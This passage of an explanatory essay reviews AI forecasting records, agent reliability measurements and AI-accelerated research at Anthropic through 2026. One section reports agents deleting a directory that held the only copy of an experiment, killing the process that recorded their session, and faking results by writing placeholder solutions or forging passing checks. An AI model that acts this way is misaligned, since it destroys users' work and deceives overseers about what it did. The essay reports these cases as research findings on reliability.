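Steinhardt adjusted his expectations and, in July 2022, published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) places the results at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Forecasters could therefore improve their predictions, at least for tests whose scores were already rising.

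A larger tournament in the same year had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
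| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters who underestimated AI test scores also overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon removal, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

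Later forecasts of test scores have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. But their forecast for a test of computer hacking was 20 points too low.

In the spring 2026 survey, experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours. This is a reason to put less weight on the same panel's date of 2050, but only a little less, because software tasks are among the easiest to grade automatically.

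### Seven conditions and a dishwasher

In April 2022, the researchers Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against rapid progress in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven achievements and offered even odds that no more than one would happen before 2026. One person accepted that bet, at $500 a side, and another accepted a version that runs to 2030.

| Condition | State on 1 January 2026 |
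| --- | --- |
| More than 80% in every subject of MMLU | Average passed 80% in 2023; unclear for every subject, partly because some answer keys contain many errors |
| A training run with 10^30 operations, or on $1 billion of hardware | Unclear; depends on cost estimates |
| More than 90% on MATH without a calculator | Met in 2024 |
| More than 80% on the hardest programming problems in a set called APPS | Unclear; developers had mostly stopped reporting it |
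| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Met in July 2025 |
| A robot that handles the dishes from start to finish at near-human speed, with errors in fewer than 1% of tests | Not met |
| A Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, in all weather and across the country | Not met |

Two conditions were enough to lose the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, before either had been met.

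Barnett attributed his mistake to relying on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. When he downloaded the problems, he judged that about 80% of them needed only standard methods. The widely noted low score came from a small, old model. Progress on MATH was therefore surprising partly because people had misjudged the test. A fast rise in scores is weaker evidence about general intelligence when the test is easier than its reputation suggests.

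In his 2023 review of the seven conditions, he thought they had been basically right only about the dishwashing robot. That condition required at least two nines of reliability (99%), but Spirit AI's robots reach one nine (90%) on simple household tasks.

Barnett also gave separate dates for two things that people call AGI. Over two years, his median date for AI that does very well on university exams had moved from 2030 to 2025, while his median for AI that radically changes the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He saw a "huge gap" between the two dates because of regulation, war and other possible delays.

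### From the Olympiad to the Millennium problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives six problems to the best school students in the world. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of them, enough for a gold medal, but no model solved the sixth. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that several systems got perfect scores a year later. By mid-August 2026, AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open research questions with proofs or counterexamples that a computer could check.

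The hardest public targets were the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In the summer of 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Some doubters thought AI would first need "entirely new architectures". The Clay Institute's president had said in June that AI was very far from producing anything serious about any of the problems.

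On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that, in the equations, a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speed. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force (Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, November 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, appeared the same month.

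How much the agents invented is in dispute. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea and the agents carried it out, which would still be far more than the sceptics expected of the agents.

The forecasts were low partly because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, and in the one earlier case it took more than seven. The official answer to the 2027 question will therefore be no. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, cut his 2027 estimate to 2% because of this rule. But he gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's figure, mainly because Hassabis had said in January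 2025 that DeepMind was 12 to 18 months from solving one of the problems, which the press later identified as Navier–Stokes. A rival solved it after 20 months, a delay factor of 1.1 to 1.7. In this case, Mayland did better by taking Hassabis's date seriously.

### Was reasoning training a new idea?

Many of these results depended on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so it matters how we classify that method. Its parts were old. DeepMind's AlphaGo had used reinforcement learning to beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and by 2022 researchers had improved small language models by training them on their own correct solutions. The laboratories added scale, better problems and a lot of trial and error.

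The answer depends on when someone made the claim. In 2020, when Kaplan's law suggested that bigger models might be enough, nobody had a working version of this training for language models, so it counts as a new idea when judging claims from that time. It also seems to have been necessary, since no model has won Olympiad gold without it. By the time Altman wrote in January 2025, o1 was already on sale, so the method doesn't count against his claim. It is still unclear whether reaching AGI takes a further idea, such as the continuous learning on Hassabis's list.

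If the method was a new idea, anyone who said in 2020 that scaling was enough was wrong about the means. But the idea arrived within about four years, and the results still came earlier than forecasters expected. Sutskever and LeCun could likewise be right that something is missing and wrong to infer that AGI is far off. The quick arrival of one idea doesn't show that the next will come quickly, though. Machine translation researchers went more than thirty years without a statistical method that worked.

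If the method counts as engineering, claims like Altman's look more accurate but become less useful, because "engineering" would then include several years of research, and nobody could have planned when it would succeed.

### Which goals came early

In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence gave 80% odds to each of several AI achievements by the end of the year. One was solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, which AI did in July. Another was organising a birthday party for about 20 children, including the invitations, food and budget. By mid-August its writer knew of no documented case, though it may well have been possible with enough setup. Organising a wedding for 100 guests, which had been given 20% odds, was still far out of reach. The writer thinks AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than predicted overall, but notes that tasks which are easy to specify, like most of those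 on the list, are easier for AI.

An agent trying to prove a theorem needs only one successful attempt. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a more than 99.99% chance of producing at least one correct proof (1 − 0.999^10,000). A proof checker can then pick it out and discard the failures with very little computation. The same kind of checker also provides the rewards that reinforcement learning needs, so mathematics and programming benefit both when models are trained and when they are used.

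AI met goals early in areas such as examinations, competition problems and proofs, where a computer could mark the work and failures did little harm. Goals have come late, or have yet to be met, where nearly every attempt has to succeed in the physical world or where other people have to cooperate. A robot at a dishwasher, for example, gets one attempt at each plate, and a party planner who sends the wrong date to 20 families can't start over. Most paid work lies between these extremes, because a computer can check some of it but mistakes in the rest affect a customer.

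## 2025–2026: how reliable AI agents are

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading a customer's files, editing a program and running the tests. A firm can leave an agent unattended only if the agent rarely fails or its failures do little harm. Nobody has a record of agent failures as direct as Waymo's crash counts, but several groups have measured how often agents fail and in what ways.

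### Timing tasks against people

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, rates them by the length of the tasks they can do. It pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt self-contained tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

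*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*₅₀)^*b*)

*S*(*t*) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Both horizons are measured by how long the task takes a person, and the agent itself usually takes much less time.

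In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives 50% horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. By spring 2026, an Anthropic model had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. METR estimates that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and have doubled every 4.3 months since 2023.

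The best models then became too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR (2026) warned in January that few of its tasks were still too hard for the latest models, and in May it added that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit. The model still misread some nuanced instructions, and METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

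The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

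The tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's testers start without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project might need much less. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

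### A constant chance of failure

Someone who wants to leave an agent alone would like to know its horizon at 99%. METR doesn't publish one, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model that gives an estimate. Suppose an agent that is still on track has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task (as measured in human working time). Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance. If it gets through a task of length *T*₅₀ half the time, it gets through a task twice as long a quarter of the time, and in general

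*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀).

Setting *S*(*t*) equal to the success rate *p* that the owner needs and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/*p*).

At an 80% success rate, an agent's horizon is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, times its horizon at 50%, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about 5 hours at 80%. At 99% the multiplier is 0.0145, which gives a horizon of about 14 minutes. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the horizon about tenfold.

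METR's own curve falls faster at first. GPT-5's two horizons imply a slope *b* of about 0.81, and the table uses that slope for an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

| Success rate needed | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, METR's curve with GPT-5's slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
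| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 12 seconds |

The lower rows are extrapolations well beyond what anyone has measured. On either curve, though, an agent that can often do two days of human work is dependable only for jobs that take a person minutes.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. This is evidence for Ord's model, in which the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, but it doesn't favour that model over METR's, because METR's curve also predicts similar rates if its slope stays fixed.

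Other evidence counts against a constant failure rate. Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR measured 25. Results from repeated attempts are stronger evidence. If every two-hour task carried the same 50% risk of failure, six attempts would all end the same way on only about 3% of tasks (2 × 0.5^6). On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so its success depended much more on the task than on luck.

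Task length isn't always a good guide to difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

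A mixture of tasks would explain most of this. If an agent finds some two-hour tasks easy and others impossible, its average success falls quickly at first, as the impossible ones appear, and then slowly. A firm could then do well by identifying the tasks the agent always completes and giving it only those. For unsorted work, Ord's formula is a useful rough guide, but GPT-5's results suggest that it overestimates performance at high success rates.

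### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Ord's model also assumes that nobody repairs a fatal mistake. If the agent, or a tool it uses, repairs a fraction *r* of them in time, fatal mistakes occur at 1 − *r* times the old rate and every horizon grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*). An agent that repairs nine mistakes in ten can handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, so the 14-minute horizon at 99% success grows to 2.3 hours. Ord noticed that people's success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than his model predicts, and suggested that people may be better at correcting themselves.

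In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (September 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs step by step. The agents were repairing software, working at a computer's command line or analysing biological data. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each run, and AI judges sorted 6,967 mistakes into 78 types.

Mistakes came in clusters. In software repair, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In command-line work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Calculations that treat every step as independent therefore misdescribe how agents fail. The clustering is compatible with Ord's model, which needs only a constant rate of first mistakes, but it makes what happens after the first mistake very important.

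Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended largely on feedback. Agents repairing software overlooked 76% of their first mistakes in their own reasoning, but still solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests exposed the fault. Agents at the command line usually noticed that something was wrong but recovered only 19% of the time, because their environment gave them less information about how to fix it.

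A rough calculation shows how much recovery matters. The software runs averaged 28 steps, so with a 3% chance of a mistake at each step, only 43% of runs would avoid mistakes. If 72% of the others recover, 84% of all runs would succeed. The command-line runs averaged 33 steps, and the same calculation gives a success rate of 17% without recovery and 32% with it. Rahman and colleagues describe their recovery rates as directional because the samples were small, but the difference between the two kinds of work is large.

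*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) suggests that runs go wrong gradually. Lee analysed 22 models that had each attempted 108 office and technical tasks three times. In 22.5% of model–task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. In those pairs, successful and failed runs chose similar tools for the first half and then gradually diverged. Each unusual choice raised the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise a single early mistake, but they found no clear turning point in about 43% of failed runs, so agents probably fail in both ways.

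Outside checks can help in either case. Lee estimates that restarting the least typical third of runs when they are three-quarters complete would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to find mistakes and used it to choose the best of several runs. This raised success on one set of command-line tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%, nearly halving the failures, but on software repairs only from 75.6% to 78.0%. The method works if each run happens on a separate copy of the files, but not if the runs take actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer.

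### Damage behind a passing grade

An agent can also complete its task and still do harm. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The project then built correctly and the run counted as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. Another agent killed the process that was recording its session and still got credit for the task.

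The researchers found 65 unsafe actions, about one for every 39 runs. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. At the same rate, a firm that ran 1,000 such tasks each day would have about 26 unsafe actions daily, about 19 of them irreversible. The rate is uncertain because the two AI judges often disagreed about what was unsafe, and many of the runs came from models that developers have since replaced.

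An automated keyword search for dangerous commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so it is a poor defence. Some agents also faked their results by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check, most often on open-ended scientific tasks, where no automatic test could expose them. When these agents failed on software or command-line tasks, the final step looked correct 84% of the time, whereas a crash in driving is usually obvious.

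### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation and nuclear power, where engineers don't judge a system by its average success rate alone.

| Dimension | Question | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Five runs of every task |
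| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Reworded instructions, reformatted data, and tools that fail 20% of the time |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | An AI judge reads the record of each run |

The researchers circulated a first version in February 2026 and later extended it to cover 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general research tasks from the GAIA test and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers dropped another 24 airline tasks that contained errors.

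Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially. The overall reliability score, which averages every dimension except safety, rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools but often failed when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Recent models were better than older ones at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some were worse. A firm that hoped to review only the doubtful cases would therefore often choose the wrong cases to review. Safety showed the clearest improvement, and the most common remaining violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

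Agents can fail less often even while their reliability score stays flat. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency of outcome is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that fails five times out of five gets a perfect score of 1. If it improves to four successes out of five, its score drops to 0.36, even though it has become far more useful. The flat score matters most for unattended service, where an agent must succeed every time. An agent that succeeds only sometimes still helps a person who checks its work. Agents have improved much faster at succeeding sometimes than at succeeding every time.

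The study is also limited to two sets of tasks and one way of running the agents on each, and its newest models are now several months old. Its conclusion can't hold at very high accuracy, because an agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts at every task has a consistency of at least 0.96.

### The Remote Labor Index

Tests built from real paid work avoid some of these problems. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, including product designs, animations, architectural drawings and data analyses. Half had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. An agent receives the same brief and files, and it succeeds if human judges decide that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

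At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and many agents delivered work that was corrupt, incomplete or amateurish. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a top score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A 41.3% success rate is less than half of one nine (90%). A taxi that completed 41% of its trips would be useless, but an agent with that success rate can still save money on freelance work. If a client tries the agent before paying a freelancer $200 for a job, the client avoids the fee 41.3% of the time and saves about $83 per job on average. Trying the agent is worthwhile if running it and inspecting its work cost less than that. At the earlier success rate of 2.5%, the saving was $5. The client still has to check every result, so the agent is useful as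 an assistant but not as an unattended service.

Firms that test agents on their own work have found weaker performance than on standard tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on its staff's tasks and that none met the standard it expects of employees. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original tasks.

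*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% success, the METR horizon for comparable models is 33 times the horizon that OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times Google's. By the OpenAI ratio, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on 33-hour METR tasks would match that rate on OpenAI tasks of about one hour. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general index of ability. But a large gap is plausible, since METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

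### How far driving predicts other work

Karpathy thinks software agents face the same slow "march of nines" toward reliability as driverless cars. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he said that production software resembles driving because a single mistake can have terrible consequences, such as leaking millions of people's personal data through a security hole. Christiano, who lost his bet on robotaxis, considers driving an unusually demanding case because in most jobs somebody can check the work before it causes harm. Patel also questioned the comparison, telling Karpathy that today's general models already have common sense, which the cars of 2015 lacked, and that a company can copy a working model almost for free, whereas someone has to build every robotaxi.

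Patel is right that language models have common sense, but it prevents fewer mistakes than one might expect. Any current model can recognize that people cross the street outside crosswalks, which Uber's self-driving software didn't account for in 2018. But the agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment didn't apply its knowledge that this was a bad idea, which a current model would recognize if asked.

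Because AI agents are easy to copy, a good one can spread quickly. A popular agent can do millions of tasks within days of its release, which exposes rare faults sooner, as Waymo's growing fleet did. But copying doesn't lower the failure rate by itself, and every copy shares the same weaknesses, much as Waymo's cars do.

Christiano's point about checking is the strongest of the three, but its strength depends on who does the checking. People are slow, and at the firm that doubled its code output, they reviewed a shrinking share of the changes. AI checkers aren't yet good enough to replace them. Of six models that Rahman and colleagues tested as judges, GPT-5.5 caught the most failed software runs, 82%, but its other results imply that it also flagged about 55% of the good ones. If an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks, such a checker sends about 57 to a person for review and misses two failures.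 Automatic tests and proof checkers do much better, but they exist for only some kinds of work.

Whether driving is a good guide therefore depends on the task, mainly on how much harm an error does, whether anyone can catch it in time, and whether anyone can undo it.

| Work | Cost of an error | Checking in time | Undoing the error | Is driving a good guide? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | A wasted attempt | A computer checks every line | Nothing to undo | No |
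| Illustration for a client | A rejected draft | The client looks at it | Ask for another | No |
| Code change before release | Some rework | Tests and reviewers catch many faults | Restore the old version | No |
| Customer refunds | Small each time, but they add up | Checking may cost as much as doing the work | Often possible | Partly |
| Choice of research direction | Months of lost work | Results arrive late | The time is gone | Partly |
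| Changes to live customer data | Possibly ruinous | A person can approve each change, slowly | Only with a backup | Mostly |
| Driving | Injury or death | No time | Impossible | Yes |

A programmer's week may include tasks from several of these rows, so Karpathy and Christiano can both be right about software. An agent can write code all day on a private copy of a program, where tests catch many of its errors and a bad version does little harm. The danger Karpathy describes arises when the code goes into service or the agent gets access to live data.

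Firms can also limit the damage an error does. With hourly backups, a firm whose agent deletes a database loses up to an hour of work instead of the whole business. An agent that can draft a payment but not send it can't pay the wrong person. Robotaxi companies have few such options, because an injury to a pedestrian can't be undone. These precautions don't make an agent more reliable, but they lower the reliability it needs. They also take integration work, and a person who has to approve every payment may become the bottleneck.

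Where checking or undoing an agent's work is impractical, agents will have to gain reliability one nine at a time, as self-driving cars did, though perhaps faster. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. Under Ord's formula, when failures are rare, the failure rate on a task of fixed length is inversely proportional to the agent's time horizon, so each nine requires a tenfold longer horizon, or 3.3 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, that is about 14 months per nine, or 17 with GPT-5's slope, compared with the 20 to 30 months implied by Karpathy's recollection of Tesla.

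An agent with a 16-hour horizon fails on 4% to 10% of tasks that take a person an hour, depending on which curve is right. Even if the doubling continued at the same pace, reaching 99.99% success on those tasks would take another three to four and a half years. That estimate is for METR's tidy tasks, and the gap that OpenAI and Epoch AI found on their own work suggests that messier jobs would take longer.

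## 2026: AI takes over part of the remaining engineering

People did the engineering in every project from the atomic bomb to the robotaxi, so the pace depended on how many skilled people a project could hire and how fast they worked. Some forecasters now argue that those projects are a poor guide to AI because AI has begun to do its own engineering. If thousands of agents can fix in months the faults that would take a human team ten years, people who say that only engineering remains could be right both about that and about how soon transformative deployment will happen.

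The argument has four steps:

1. AI research has goals that a computer can measure, such as a model's loss or its score on a test.
2. AI is very good at pursuing measurable goals.
3. AI will therefore speed up AI research, and the faster research will produce much more general systems.
4. Those systems will solve what remains, including rare failures and integration.

Patel bases the first two steps on a comparison with mathematics, where AI has solved very hard problems without showing that it can ask deep new questions. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so proving things is only part of their job. AI companies mainly want a training recipe that works, which is valuable even if nobody can explain it. Patel therefore expects AI's persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields to achieve even more in AI research than in mathematics.

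### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. Between mid-August and late October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff worked inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work.

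The team measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate is 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

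METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If the effects of AI and the other causes multiply, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8).

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the gain to AI, so readers have better grounds for believing that the acceleration happened than that AI caused most of it. The index also covers only tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of its tests.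 METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

The finding surprised many people who follow the field. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump as the explanation for the change, although the released models alone do not.

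### How much faster the researchers work

A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, estimates the size of that change in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. If each source contributed half of the old pace and computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double that pace (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

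Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast as before to double or triple that pace. Cotra raises the requirement to about ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research moves faster.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But in May METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The agreement may therefore be partly luck.

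### What Anthropic and OpenAI counted

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 groups. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was on a scale from no AI to full autonomy.

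Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous. Because Claude also did the rating, the steep rise is probably more trustworthy than the 26% figure, provided the rater's biases stayed the same. The index records who does the work, so it can't show whether the results are better.

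Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub supports this caution, since it found that agents raised commits far more than releases.

OpenAI's figures measure spending. According to Patel, the tenth of its researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. This shows that the researchers wanted the agents' help, but it doesn't show what they got for the money.

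### Choosing which experiment to run

Research involves deciding which experiments are worth running, as well as running them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill of choosing experiments separately from programming. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. A model or a human expert proposed each experiment, and the same coding agent ran them all and reported the results. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI.

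The main score is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the 24 experts' best attempt on each problem, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

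Other results from the same test are less dramatic. The quality of the final solutions has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Models have therefore become much quicker at matching an expert's result, but have improved more steadily at surpassing it. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a small gain was luck, whereas the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance.

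Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 of their experiments, and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. But the experts' submissions had no new components either, so the test doesn't show that people would have been more inventive in 40 hours of computing.

TasteVal does not test coordination with other researchers or the choice of research problem, which may matter most. Its tasks also run on a single chip and usually return a score within ten minutes. A large training run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a badly chosen experiment wastes much more time and computing power.

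### Forecasts made in November

METR's assessment was the main reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, moved its dates forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the new forecasts for two milestones. A company reaches the first when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. The second is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task.

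| Forecaster | Goal | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
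| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of the first milestone in several ways. Extending the trend in research judgment gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's automation index gives late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the underlying data comes from one company.

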